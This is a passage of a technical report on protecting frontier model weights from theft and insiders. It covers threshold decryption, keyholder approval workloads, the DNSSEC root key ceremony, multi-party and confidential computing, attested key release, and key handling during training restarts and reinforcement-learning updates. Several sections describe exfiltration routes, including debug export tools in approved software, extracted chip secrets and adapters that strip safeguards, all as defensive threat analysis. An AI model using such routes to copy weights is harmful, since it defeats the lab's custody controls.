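Other designs are much faster. DiSE, a threshold encryption system from 2018, reached up to a million operations per second in its fastest version, according to NIST's *DiSE* page. That figure is hard to compare with the others, because Dey and colleagues put the version that withstands misbehaving servers at a few hundred operations per second at most. Their own system decrypts over 6,000 records per second. *EQuADiSE* (Sinha, Patranabis and Mukhopadhyay, 2026) describes a newer variant that has higher throughput than all earlier versions of DiSE and is also designed to resist quantum computers.

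A thief can copy encrypted weights today and wait for a quantum computer large enough to decrypt them. Such a computer could break the scheme in the example above and both decryption schemes that Barbaraci and colleagues tested. The weights may have lost most of their value by then, but a lab building a new system has little reason to take the chance. Brandão and Peralta note that NIST plans to disallow its quantum-vulnerable standards for signatures and public-key encryption by 2035.

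### No standard yet

NIST has not standardized threshold decryption. In January 2026, it called for research teams to submit specifications, working code and measurements to inform later recommendations. Teams first had to present their plans, and NIST lists 60 plans from three rounds. About two thirds concern digital signatures. Fewer cover what a lab would need to unlock files, namely threshold decryption and threshold versions of standard ciphers such as AES.

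The original timetable had complete submissions due on 19 October 2026 and a first NIST report in about 2027. The third round of talks ended only on 13 October, and in late November NIST had still not confirmed the deadlines. A lab can go ahead without a standard, and companies already sell threshold key management, for example to guard cryptocurrency. But the lab would have to choose a scheme and have it reviewed without an official recommendation.

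### Counting approvals

The speeds above are for machines that answer automatically. If they answer every request this way, the scheme protects against someone who breaks into one or two of them, but not against an insider who sends a request. To stop the insider, people have to review requests before approving them.

Suppose each approval takes a keyholder two minutes, enough to read a short request and check who sent it. The table applies this to the 4,320 checkpoints of the 90-day run, with three keyholders needed each time. The figures are an upper limit because they include every checkpoint, as if the lab kept and eventually opened them all.

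| One approval opens | Approvals | Time for each of three keyholders | Data opened by one approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint | 4,320 | 144 hours | 12 TB |
| One day's checkpoints | 90 | 3 hours | 576 TB |
| The whole run | 1 | 2 minutes | 52,000 TB |

With one approval per checkpoint, each keyholder would spend more than an hour and a half a day on approvals for three months, and would likely stop reading the requests. Three hours in total over the same period is about the time a short weekly meeting would take, and a lab would have little reason to object to two minutes.

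Approving each of the 10,000 files in a checkpoint separately would be absurd. It would take every keyholder 164 years of uninterrupted clicking.

### The price of a wide key

The last column of the table shows what the lab gives up in return. Dey and colleagues discuss the simplest way to reduce contact with key servers, which is to encrypt a large part of a dataset under one long-term key. Any program that needs a single record must then receive that key, which also decrypts everything else, so an attacker who takes over the program gets the whole dataset.

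The number of terabytes stolen is a poor measure of the damage from a theft of model weights. Two neighboring checkpoints are nearly the same model, so a thief with one gains little from the other, but early and late checkpoints differ much more. If one key covers the whole run, a researcher who asks for a weak checkpoint from the first week also gets access to the finished model. A sensible lab would therefore start a new key whenever the model becomes notably more capable, and would keep separate keys for recovery checkpoints, milestones and variants without safeguards. This takes perhaps a dozen keys per run. At two minutes each, opening all of them once would take a keyholder less than half an hour.

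An approval is also hard to take back, because someone may have copied the run key while it was in a machine's memory. The lab can quickly re-encrypt the data keys under a new run key, but a thief who also copied the old encrypted data keys, which are small and easy to take, could still open the old files. To be safe, the lab has to re-encrypt the files themselves under new data keys and destroy the old versions, including backups. Re-encrypting the 264 TB that a lab might keep after thinning out its checkpoints would take the 1,000 hosts a little over two minutes, but finding every backup would take longer.

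### One human approval, many small releases

A lab can avoid part of this trade-off if it splits the run key among the keyholders, as it does the root key, and their machines release only data keys. The three keyholders might approve a rule such as "the evaluation team's cluster may read this run's milestones until Friday". Their machines then apply the rule to each request, release one data key at a time and keep a record. If something looks wrong on Wednesday, the keyholders can withdraw the rule, and files whose keys have not been released stay locked.

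The people still spend two minutes, but less leaks if the cluster is compromised on the first day. The machines can keep up if all the files in a checkpoint share a data key. At 64 requests per second, releasing 4,320 data keys takes 68 seconds. With a separate key for each of the 43 million files, it would take nearly eight days.

Dey and colleagues' system suits this use because they designed it for time-ordered records, such as a payment company's transactions. It arranges the records as the leaves of a binary tree, where each branch splits in two. One exchange with the key servers yields a key for a whole branch and nothing outside it. A day's 48 checkpoints would take between two and seven exchanges, depending on where the day starts in the tree. The tradeoff is that encryption is slower, at about 3,000 records per second, and each record grows by roughly 500 bytes, but neither would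 matter to a lab that saves twice an hour.

The weakness is that software enforces the rule, as in two-party authorization. An attacker would have to change it on three independently run machines instead of one, which is a real improvement if the keyholders, not the lab's administrators, control those machines. Even without changing the rule, anyone who controls the approved cluster can request everything the rule allows. The keyholders' machines also need to verify which machine sent a request and what software it runs, which is the purpose of attested key release.

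### The ceremony behind the internet's address book

A small group of people guards the root key of the internet's domain name system (DNS) in much this way. DNS translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that computers can detect forged answers. The signatures form a chain that ends in one key, the root key-signing key. Anyone who stole it could help forge answers for any name on the internet.

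IANA, which maintains the internet's central registries, brings that key out about four times a year. According to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), those present include staff of ICANN, the nonprofit responsible for the DNS, and of Verisign, which signs the root's daily data. Outside auditors and trusted representatives of the internet community also attend.

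IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the rules. The complete key is inside an HSM, and three of seven officers must insert their credentials to activate the HSM. None of the seven may belong to ICANN, to its subsidiary that runs the ceremony, or to Verisign, and enough of them must stay in the room for as long as the HSM is active. The policy prints the PIN for all the smartcards, 11223344, so security evidently depends on the locked facility, the safe-deposit boxes and the witnesses rather than on the PIN.

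The module holds the whole key, so this is not threshold decryption. IANA uses Shamir-style sharing only for emergencies. It splits a second key, which encrypts the backups, among seven outside representatives, any five of whom can restore it. Each representative must prove every year that they still have their share.

IANA set aside four hours for *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026), held in California on 12 August, and kept the next day free in case something went wrong. The main task was to sign the zone-signing keys that Verisign would use for everyday signing from October to December. During those three months, Verisign can sign as often as it likes without calling the keyholders back. A keyholder who attended all four ceremonies in a year would spend about 16 hours in them, plus travel.

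In a lab's key hierarchy, the run key would correspond to the zone-signing key. Keyholders could meet before a large run or a major release and authorize a key for a defined period and purpose. The precedent shows that independent outsiders can do this reliably for years when they know the dates well in advance. Verisign prepares its request a month or two ahead, and IANA must be able to hold a ceremony on 30 days' notice. A researcher who wants to compare two checkpoints the same day couldn't wait that long.

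Short expiry dates limit the damage from a stolen DNS key, but nothing similar protects model weights once they are decrypted. Each signature from a DNS key ceremony is valid for at most 21 days, and none may expire more than 180 days ahead, so a stolen zone-signing key soon loses its authority. A thief who copies decrypted weights can run them indefinitely without a new signature.

IANA has also had to plan for keyholders who cannot come. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, it changed its policy to allow signatures made further in advance than usual. The operator has to lock these away until they fall within the 180 days, and executives of both organizations have to agree. A lab would need a similar rule, preferably written before an emergency, and would have to make sure that the rule is not an easier way to get access to the weights than through the three keyholders.

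### When protecting the base protects the rest

Customers' fine-tunes could add thousands of entries to the hierarchy, but many of them may not need threshold custody. An adapter is useless without its base model, so a thief who takes only adapters can't run them if the base is under custody. The lab still has reason to guard the adapters, mainly because they may reveal something about the customers' data, but it can do so with ordinary access controls.

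This works only while a thief cannot get the base model, or something close to it, elsewhere. It fails if the base is open-weight. An adapter would probably still work tolerably on a checkpoint saved shortly before the final one, so those checkpoints need the same protection as the base.

A lab could store its helpful-only variant in the same way, as a small adapter that removes the safeguards from the released model. That would save 2 TB and leave one fewer complete model to guard. But an insider who can load adapters into a running copy of the base could use the helpful-only variant without stealing anything or asking a keyholder, so the lab would still need to control who can load that adapter.

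The protection ends when the lab merges an adapter into the base, which it may do to serve the model slightly faster. Merging adds the adapter's corrections to the original weights once and saves the result as a new, full-size file. The merged model runs without the base, so locking the base doesn't protect it.

A merged copy also puts the base model at risk, because a thief who has both the merged model and the adapter can subtract the adapter and recover the original weights, apart from small rounding errors. One merged fine-tune on a poorly guarded server, with its adapter nearby, can therefore expose the base model even if the keyholders protect the base model's own files. Merged models, full fine-tunes and compressed versions are all complete models, so each needs its own data key under a run or class key that the keyholders control.

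## Can weights stay protected while a model is running?

There are two ways to protect weights while a model runs. A lab can split the weights among several computers that run the model together without any one of them ever holding all the weights, or it can decrypt the weights only inside hardware designed to keep the machine's operator out. Splitting gives the stronger guarantee but makes a large model at least a thousand times slower. The protected hardware is much faster, but the lab has to trust the chip maker, the approved software and everyone with physical access to the machines.

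### What a running model exposes

Encryption protects data stored on a disk or moving across a network. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, points out that this protection ends when a model processes a customer's prompt, which then sits unencrypted in memory. The weights are exposed in the same way, because an accelerator has to multiply their actual values, which ordinary encryption scrambles.

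A replica of the 2-terabyte model from the earlier examples, spread over 16 accelerators, keeps 125 gigabytes of readable weights in each. The replica uses these weights for every token, so they stay there until it shuts down, perhaps weeks later. Copying all 2 terabytes at 1 gigabyte per second takes 33 minutes.

Ordinary access rules do little to stop people who control the machine a model runs on. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) lists cloud providers and cluster administrators among those with this control who could leak information about the model. Threshold custody is supposed to stop much the same people.

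### Multiplying with shares

Secure multi-party computation lets several computers calculate a result from shares of the data without reassembling the data. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes a simple scheme in which the shares are numbers that add up to the secret. On the eleven-hour clock used earlier for Shamir's scheme, a weight of 7 could be split into 10 on server A and 8 on server B, because 10 + 8 = 18, which is 7 on the clock. Either number alone is compatible with every possible weight.

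Suppose the model has to multiply this weight by an input of 3. Server A calculates 10 × 3 = 30, which is 8 on the clock, and server B calculates 8 × 3 = 24, which is 2. They can do this without exchanging anything. Their results add up to 10, which matches the ordinary calculation, since 7 × 3 = 21 is also 10 on the clock.

This works only if both servers can safely see the input, which isn't the case in a language model. Each layer's input is the previous layer's output, and anyone who sees enough of a layer's inputs and outputs can work out its weights. In this example, an input of 3 and an output of 10 are enough to reveal the 7. Each server must therefore hold only a share of each input as well.

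To multiply two shared numbers, they use random numbers prepared in advance. Say these are 4 and 9, with a product of 36, which is 3 on the clock. Each server gets only shares of the three numbers. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The servers subtract the first random number from the weight and reveal the difference, 7 − 4 = 3.
2. They subtract the second from the input and reveal that difference too, 3 − 9 = −6, which is 5. Since the 4 and the 9 are random and secret, the differences tell nobody anything about the 7 or the 3.
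3. They add up the prepared product, the first difference times 9, the second difference times 4, and the two differences multiplied together. That makes 3 + 27 + 20 + 15 = 65, which is 10.

Each server can do the third step on its own shares, so the result is also split into shares and ready for the next layer. A matrix product uses only multiplications and additions, and the servers can process a whole matrix of weights this way with one exchange of messages.

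### Steps that need more messages

Between the matrix products, a model applies other functions, such as a simple one that replaces every negative number with zero. Let 6 to 10 on the clock stand for −5 to −1, and suppose server A's share is 10. If server B's share is 8, the number is 7, which stands for −4 and should become zero. If server B's share is 5, the number is 4 and should stay as it is. Server A's share is 10 in both cases, so it can't tell from that share whether the number is negative. The two servers have to exchange several rounds of messages to compare the number with zero without revealing it.

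Rounding causes similar trouble. Multiplying two decimal numbers produces extra decimal places, which the servers have to cut off, and the correct cut depends on a carry between the two shares. Ma, Li and Schmid write in *FuseFSS* (2026) that graphics processors can already make the matrix products fast, and that most of the remaining overhead comes from these functions and the rounding. On an ordinary machine, the matrix products take up most of the computation.

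The messages are a particular problem for custody because independent keyholders should be in different places. To use made-up but moderate numbers, if a model has 80 layers, each layer needs 20 rounds of messages, and a round takes 50 milliseconds between distant cities, the waiting alone adds 80 seconds to every token. Putting all the servers in one building removes most of the delay but makes the keyholders less independent.

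### Minutes per token

*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems that use cryptography to hide a user's prompt, a model's weights or both. The largest model that any of them ran under full protection had 13 billion parameters, in 2024. Comparable systems from 2025 and 2026 reached only 7 or 8 billion. A 70-billion-parameter model has been run, but with only part of the data encrypted.

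The table gives their figures for one token. The last two columns are projections from published measurements, not tests.

| System | How it works | 7 to 13 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA (2024) | Two servers, plus a dealer who prepares keys | 23 to 38 seconds | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| PUMA (2023) | Three servers with shares | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
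| BumbleBee (2025) | A client and a server | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
| NEXUS (2025) | One server that calculates on encrypted data, 32 requests at a time | 52 seconds | 8 minutes | 44 minutes |

An ordinary 70-billion-parameter model on a single machine takes tens of milliseconds per token. At 30 milliseconds per token, a 300-token answer takes 9 seconds, while the same answer would take five and a half days at PUMA's projected speed.

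The rows are hard to compare. SIGMA's times leave out preparation, which requires 255 to 419 gigabytes of single-use keys per query, and Das and colleagues project 1.4 terabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters. Sending that much over a fast local network takes about 20 minutes, far longer than the calculation takes. PUMA's 164 seconds are for the second token, after the system has processed the prompt. This is probably why *From Models to Services* (2026) gives a higher figure for PUMA, about five minutes per token.

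BumbleBee and NEXUS would not help with custody. They hide the client's prompt from the company and the weights from the client, but the company's own server has the complete weights. A lab worried about its own administrators needs a system like PUMA, in which no server has the complete weights. Even for such systems, the published figures are optimistic, because 55 of the 62 systems assume that all participants follow the protocol and only try to learn from what they see, and a disloyal insider has no reason to follow it. SIGMA's dealer is also a risk, because a dealer who works with one of the servers can remove the masks and read everything.

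Protected inference is getting faster, but slowly relative to the speedup it still needs. Ma and colleagues beat SIGMA's speed by a factor of 1.24 to 1.5 on smaller models, in a design that treats the weights as public unless stated otherwise. Cutting SIGMA's projected two minutes to 30 milliseconds would take about 20 successive 1.5-fold improvements. Training would be infeasible, because a 90-day run would take almost 250 years if it slowed down by a factor of 1,000, the low end of the range that Das and colleagues give for inference.

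Multi-party computation is the only arrangement discussed here that keeps the threshold in force while the model runs. Keyholders could stop the model at any time by switching off their servers, and nobody would have a copy. For now, the technique is practical for a 32-byte key, where the same idea takes a fraction of a second, but not for a frontier model.

### How a machine gets a key without a person

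Confidential computing leaves the weights whole and tries to prevent people from accessing them. The processor isolates part of the machine's memory so that the operating system and the administrator's tools cannot read it. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP do this for an entire virtual machine, a software-defined computer that runs inside a physical one. Nvidia's H100 accelerator extends the protection to its own memory, which holds the weights while the model runs. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT managers in which 18% said their organizations already used confidential computing in production and another 57% were testing it.

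Isolation alone doesn't tell a distant keyholder what is running inside. For that, the machine has to prove its state before it gets the key. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, describes such an exchange in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. With the machine's start included, it goes like this:

1. **Measured boot.** As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it. The hashes add up to a measurement, a fingerprint of everything that has been loaded.
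2. **Challenge.** The program that will run the model asks a key broker, a server that can release the key, for access. The broker sends back a random number that it will accept only once, so nobody can reuse an old report.
3. **Attestation.** The program creates a temporary pair of keys. The processor signs the measurement, the random number and the public half of the pair, using a secret that its manufacturer put there. If the policy requires it, the accelerator supplies a signed report too.
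4. **Policy check.** The broker checks that the signatures lead back to the manufacturer, that nobody has revoked them, and that the measurement is on the approved list. Any mismatch means no key.
5. **Key delivery.** The broker encrypts the data key with the temporary public key. Someone who forwards another machine's report gets a message they can't read.
6. **Decryption.** The program recovers the data key and decrypts the weights inside the protected memory of the processor and accelerators.

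No person takes part in any of these steps. A replica that crashes at three in the morning can restart without waking anyone.

### From approving uses to approving software

The keyholders approve a policy in advance, for example that a certain serving program may open a certain model on certain types of chip until the end of March. This takes them the same effort whether the lab starts one replica or 625. It also fills a gap in the time-limited rules from the previous section, because the keyholders' machines can check which program is making the request.

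The lab still needs to split the key. If one broker holds the whole key, its administrator may be able to release it regardless of the policy. With the threshold decryption described earlier, each of five keyholders can run a broker that holds one share and checks the attestation independently. The data key is then whole only inside the protected memory of a machine that three brokers have checked. An insider would have to corrupt three brokers, get a bad program onto the approved list, or defeat the hardware.

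The second of these deserves the most attention because an approved measurement identifies a program but doesn't make it safe. Siddique warns that attestation doesn't remove a program's export function. If the serving program includes a debugging tool that can write memory to disk, an insider can use that tool to copy the weights from a program the keyholders approved.

Keyholders therefore have to review software, which is much harder than reviewing a request. They first see only a string of random-looking characters. To connect it to human-readable source code, they need a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same files. OPAQUE says its own software kit builds reproducibly, with two independent builds giving identical output across 5,948 files, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026).

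Then someone has to read the code. If a lab changes 3,000 lines of its serving software a week and a careful reviewer gets through 300 lines an hour, the review takes ten hours a week, compared with two minutes to approve a single request in the previous section's example. Few keyholders would do this themselves, so they would have to hire reviewers who don't answer to the lab. The lab can reduce the work by keeping the code that handles decrypted weights small and changing it rarely. It could also publish the code. Kerner reports that Cohere, a Canadian AI company, plans to publish the serving software for its confidential product so that outside auditors can check that it doesn't log, export or leak data. Cohere's aim is to protect customers' data from Cohere, but the same check would be useful for weights.

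A security fix changes the program's measurement, so the fixed program can't open the model until the keyholders approve it. The old program, with its known hole, can still open the model until they withdraw their approval. A lab would need keyholders who can do both within hours.

This is reasonable for serving, where the same program runs on hundreds of machines for days. It is a poor fit for research, because a researcher may change a program 20 times in an afternoon, and each version has a new measurement to approve. The lab could approve a general research environment instead, but an environment that runs any code its users write will also run code that copies the weights.

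### The cost in speed

Confidential computing slows a model down far less than multi-party computation does. *SpliTEE* (2026) compared models with three and four billion parameters on an ordinary processor, on a processor protected by Intel's TDX, and on an unprotected accelerator. On average, the ordinary processor was 13 times slower than the accelerator and the protected one 14 times slower. Nearly all of the slowdown came from not using an accelerator. The protection added roughly 8% to the running time, although because these figures are rounded, the true value could be anywhere from nothing to 16%.

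In one of these tests, the protected processor took almost 83 seconds to generate 800 tokens, or about a tenth of a second per token. PUMA took 164 seconds to generate one token with a model about twice as large.

No lab would serve a frontier model on ordinary processors, so the relevant overhead is that of protected accelerators working in large groups, which is less certain. *Confidential LLM Inference* includes tests of a protected H100 with a seven-billion-parameter model, less than a hundredth the size of the trillion-parameter example. Forough and colleagues list the overhead of protected accelerators at the scale of large language models as one of six open problems.

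The cost probably depends on how much data has to leave protected memory, because the chips must encrypt whatever they send each other. Some rough arithmetic shows how much this varies:

- With one accelerator, hardly anything leaves the chip once the weights are loaded. A token going in or out is a few bytes.
- With 16 accelerators, the chips have to combine their partial results in every layer. If the model has 100 layers, combines results twice in each, and passes on 16,384 two-byte numbers every time, that makes 6.6 megabytes per token. A replica that produces 1,000 tokens per second would have to encrypt 6.6 gigabytes per second.
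- In training, each copy of the model also has to combine its adjustments with those of the other copies after every step. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model has 2 terabytes of adjustments per step.

Hardware that encrypts these links at full speed would keep the overhead small in all three cases. If the data has to pass through the host's processor instead, training could slow down badly. A lab can't learn much from a test on one accelerator about which of these outcomes to expect on 10,000.

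If protection slows a cluster by 2%, a lab needs either about 200 extra accelerators to do the work of 10,000 or almost two extra days to finish a 90-day training run. At 10%, it needs about 1,100 extra accelerators or 10 extra days. The smaller slowdown seems acceptable for protecting a company's most valuable asset, but the larger one would be contentious, particularly if a competitor avoided it.

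Security experts still want the technology. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks what the field should work on, with help from more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society. Confidential computing for weights, code and data came fourth in importance, and a purpose-built tamper-proof module for weights came eighth. Their inclusion suggests that neither is finished.

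### A trial in which either side could refuse

In one trial, two organizations shared control over a running model, not just its files. The nonprofit OpenMined ran the trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes the problem the trial was meant to solve. A government may want to test whether a model can provide too much information about biological weapons, but its test questions are secret. The model's developer wants the test done but won't hand over the weights.

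OpenMined used a secure enclave, the kind of isolated area described above. Anthropic supplied the model, and the institute supplied biology questions with answers and the code to run the test. Anthropic could read that code but not the questions. Both sides had to approve every computation. The enclave then produced certificates proving that it had run only the code both had approved.

Once the model and the questions were in the enclave, the test took less than two hours. It was a trial of the procedure with nothing secret to protect, because both the model and the questions were already public. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and whose largest version has 1.5 billion parameters. A trillion-parameter model is more than 600 times that size and needs many accelerators, which would all have to be inside the protected area. Beers and Toner say that the largest models will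 require significant engineering work but that the basic research problems are solved. They are clearly right about the engineering, but their claim about the research is harder to accept fully, because overhead at this scale was still on a list of open problems in 2026.

The trial is interesting for custody because the veto applied to what the model did. But in a two-of-two arrangement like this, a lab could veto a test whose results it fears. Beers and Toner see this problem in OpenMined's work generally and suggest laws that would require companies to allow important research.

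The two parties can negotiate every computation during a planned outside evaluation that lasts several weeks, but this is impractical for a research team or a service that answers thousands of requests a second. In those cases, they would have to approve a program in advance and let it run, which brings back the problem of reviewing software.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE has tried to create a common format for attested key release. In September 2026 it released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open specification with a software kit and a set of tests. It is still a developer preview, the specification has not reached version 1.0, and most public information about it comes from OPAQUE.

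The intended user is a lab whose customer insists on running the model on its own machines, perhaps because a government wants it inside the country. The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and states the conditions for unlocking them, such as the approved measurements and the required hardware evidence. It is signed by the model's builder and a custodian, who runs the key broker, the service that releases the key. This resembles threshold custody, since neither should be able to change the conditions alone. But the signatures cover only the conditions, and the published description has a single key broker, so a lab would also have to split the key.

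The broker must also know in advance which manifest to trust. In OPAQUE's example, the broker's settings specify the manifest's identity, because an attacker could otherwise substitute a different manifest with valid signatures of its own. Anyone who can change those settings can choose which manifest the broker trusts, so no one at a lab should be able to change them alone.

In a small demonstration in Siddique's article, a program with the approved measurement received the key, while one with a changed measurement did not. This shows that the logic works, but the demonstration ran in ordinary software with invented hardware evidence, a placeholder key and no model. The 91 tests that come with the kit also use invented certificates, and they skip the cryptographic check of the accelerator. OPAQUE says it has run the real exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers in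 Microsoft's and Google's clouds. That is more convincing, but Help Net Security presents it as the company's own claim and notes that builders need to test the hardware they plan to use.

One feature that would be valuable to any lab requires a running program to renew its authorization at set intervals, or else stop serving and erase its key. Keyholders could therefore withdraw a model that is already running, which ordinary custody doesn't allow. But a broken broker would stop the service too. With hourly renewal, an outage of little more than an hour would shut down every replica. The feature also depends on the program working as intended. Siddique concedes that a change of state in the software doesn't prove that the key is gone from memory, and the feature won't erase a copy that someone has already taken out.

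### People who can touch the machine

Commercial confidential computing generally isn't designed to withstand an attacker with physical access to the hardware, and researchers have published attacks that use such access to break attestation. According to Help Net Security, OPAQUE refers to this research and doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

Extracting a chip's secret endangers more than the machine that contains the chip. The broker releases keys based on a signature, and a signature made with the extracted secret is identical to one made by the chip. An attacker with that secret could make an ordinary computer pass for an approved one and request every key that the policy allows. Withdrawing the approval after that computer has the weights would not protect them.

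Physical access to the servers is a bigger risk in a lab's own data center than in a commercial cloud. A cloud provider has little interest in taking its own servers apart, but under threshold custody the suspect may be a lab executive who can give orders to the technicians and decide who enters the building. The guards and the people monitoring the cameras would then have to report to someone else, as the keyholders do.

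Brokers can limit the damage by releasing keys only to listed machines at known sites, by refusing unusual numbers of requests, and by giving each machine access to one model instead of all of them. These measures don't protect against the chip maker, because every attestation depends on its secrets. If the chip maker signs a false report, whether by choice or because a government forces it to, it can deceive all five brokers at once.

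## Can custody keep pace with training?

A training run reads its weights many times, often at unpredictable times. Custody can keep pace if machines release the keys under rules the keyholders approved in advance. If people have to approve each read, even a ten-minute wait is expensive in pretraining, and two weeks of reinforcement learning could require thousands of approvals.

### Restarting after a failure

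A training job can save checkpoints without the keyholders, but it needs a key to open them. When it restarts after a failure, it normally opens the latest one, and thousands of accelerators sit idle until it does.

Meta's Llama 3 run, described earlier, had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days on about 16,000 accelerators. The table shows what the run would have lost if the restart after each failure had also waited for keyholders. It assumes a price of $2 per accelerator-hour and no further failures during the wait.

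| | 10 minutes per restart | 4 hours per restart |
|---|---|---|
| Total waiting time | 70 hours | 1,676 hours |
| Idle accelerator-hours | 1.1 million | 27 million |
| Cost | $2.2 million | $54 million |
| Length of the 54-day run | 57 days | 124 days |

Ten minutes would be a fast response from three people who may all be asleep. Four hours is more realistic at night, and with waits that long the accelerators would have spent more time idle than training. Larger clusters stop more often. If accelerators fail at the same rate as Meta's did, a run on 100,000 of them would stop about every 30 minutes, and a ten-minute wait after each stop would take up a quarter of the run.

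Labs try to restart failed training runs without human help. Poolside, a company that builds coding models, trained one of them on 6,144 accelerators. According to its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), its software detects a failure, replaces the broken machine and resumes from the latest checkpoint, and calls an engineer only if that doesn't work. Waiting ten minutes for keyholders would waste 1,024 accelerator-hours at each restart. Poolside also replaced its scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, after delays had grown to tens of minutes. Assigning a job now takes less than a minute, so Poolside is unlikely to accept a ten-minute wait for keyholders.

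### Restarting without a keyholder

Some restarts can recover the training state from other machines instead of a stored file. Large runs usually train several identical copies of the model side by side, each on its own group of machines, so a replacement machine could get its part of the training state from a healthy group. In the tiered checkpoints described earlier, a neighboring machine similarly holds a recent copy in memory. Neither method requires a key from the keyholders, but only because the copies are already outside custody.

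For the other restarts, the job could hold the key to its latest checkpoint in the protected memory of several machines. If one failed, the surviving machines would pass the key to its replacement after checking the replacement's attestation. If the whole cluster lost power, every copy of the key would disappear and the lab would have to call the keyholders. A four-hour wait on 16,000 accelerators would waste 64,000 accelerator-hours, worth $128,000 at the same assumed price, which a lab could bear once or twice in a run.

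Only one group of machines needs to decrypt the checkpoint at each restart, which keeps the number of key releases low. At Poolside, the machines running one copy of the model read the file from storage and send the weights to the others over the cluster's internal network, which avoids overloading the storage system. Encrypting the stored file doesn't protect the weights as they move between machines, so the network links need their own encryption.

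Human approval fits better when a run has gone wrong and engineers want to return to a checkpoint from last week. The engineers are already awake and may need hours to work out what happened, so they can ask the keyholders for approval in the meantime.

### Sending new weights during reinforcement learning

Generating the model's practice attempts can take up to 83% of reinforcement learning time in reasoning tasks, according to *Laminar* (Sheng, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Many labs therefore generate them on separate machines with software built for that purpose. The trainer, which adjusts the weights, has to keep sending these machines the new weights, or they will generate attempts with an outdated model. Poolside sends new weights after every two adjustments and discards attempts by a model more than ten adjustments old.

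These transfers can take only seconds. *fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the AI search company Perplexity that updates a trillion-parameter model in 1.3 seconds, sending the weights from 256 training accelerators to 128 that generate attempts. Each training accelerator writes its part directly into the memory of the accelerators that need it. Older systems first collected all the weights on one accelerator, whose network connection limited the speed. Meta's *LlamaRL* (2025) reports about 2 seconds for terabyte-scale models on thousands of accelerators.

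Ordinary networks are much slower. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) cite a run in which Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model on machines in different places. Sending out the model's 62 gigabytes of weights took an average of 14 minutes per round, or about 0.6 gigabits per second. A ten-minute approval would raise that to 24 minutes. The same approval would make each update in Perplexity's system more than 400 times slower.

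Whether a slow update stops the work depends on the design. In the common design that *When Shards Fly* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) aims to improve, the trainer and the generating machines all pause until the last machine has the new weights. The paper cites a measurement from *WeightBridge* (2026) in which such transfers left accelerators idle for up to 27% of the running time. *WeightBridge* also explains that removing a delay from every update shortens the job by that delay times the number of updates. By the same rule, requiring an approval for every update lengthens the job by the approval time multiplied by the number of updates.

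Sheng and colleagues avoid the common pause by putting relay machines between the trainer and the generating machines. Each generating machine fetches the latest weights from a relay when it finishes its current work. This is faster, but it puts extra copies of the weights on the relays and replaces one planned transfer with many at unpredictable times.

### 4,032 updates in two weeks

For example, a training run that sends new weights every five minutes for 14 days would send 4,032 updates. If each approval took two minutes, each of the three keyholders would spend 134 hours on approvals, or 67 hours a week. If the machines paused for each approval, the run would take almost 20 days instead of 14.

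The schedule is an even bigger problem than the hours. Keyholders can approve a batch of finished checkpoints on Monday morning, but they can't batch these updates, because each one exists only after the model has practiced with the previous one. Somebody therefore has to be on duty for each share day and night. If each person works 40 hours a week, that takes at least five people per share, so at least 15 people could use the three shares, even though custody is supposed to keep that number small.

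The keyholders would also have no basis for approving one update and refusing another. Each update has the same sender, recipients and purpose as the last, and nobody can tell from a list of numbers whether the model has learned something dangerous.

Machines can keep pace. The three-of-five decryption test described earlier took less than 200 milliseconds per key, or at most about 13 minutes for all 4,032 updates. If each of 100 generating machines requested its own key for every update, the system would receive 403,200 requests, or one every three seconds on average. A modest threshold system can handle 64 per second.

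The lab could even do without a new key for each update. In Perplexity's system, a controller plans at the start which weights each accelerator will send to which others, and the trainer follows this plan for every update. The receiving machines run no software to accept a transfer and get no signal that one is under way. Any check on their side therefore has to happen before the first transfer, when the machines set up their connections. The lab could verify every machine then and set up encrypted links that last for the whole run.

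Encrypting those links is harder than encrypting checkpoints. The 128 receiving accelerators are in 16 hosts. If they hold four copies of a one-terabyte model, each host receives 250 gigabytes per update. A host's ordinary processors would take about two minutes to decrypt this at the 2 gigabytes per second assumed earlier, while the whole transfer takes 1.3 seconds today. Sending full updates at today's speed therefore requires encryption in the network cards or the accelerators themselves. A lab without such hardware can send less data per update.

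### Sending only the weights that changed

Reinforcement learning changes the weights in such small steps that most disappear when the weights are rounded to two bytes. The generating machines normally use these two-byte weights, which have only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky explain that a weight's two-byte copy usually changes only if the weight moves by about 1/256 of its size. For a weight of 0.01, that is roughly 0.00004. A typical step is 0.000003, so it takes about 13 steps in the same direction to change the two-byte copy. The trainer's four-byte copy records every step, so nothing is lost in the meantime.

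In experiments with models of up to seven billion parameters, about 99% of the two-byte weights stayed exactly the same from one training step to the next. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found at least 98% in models of up to 671 billion parameters. The changed weights are scattered through the whole model, so the trainer has to send the position of each one along with its new value.

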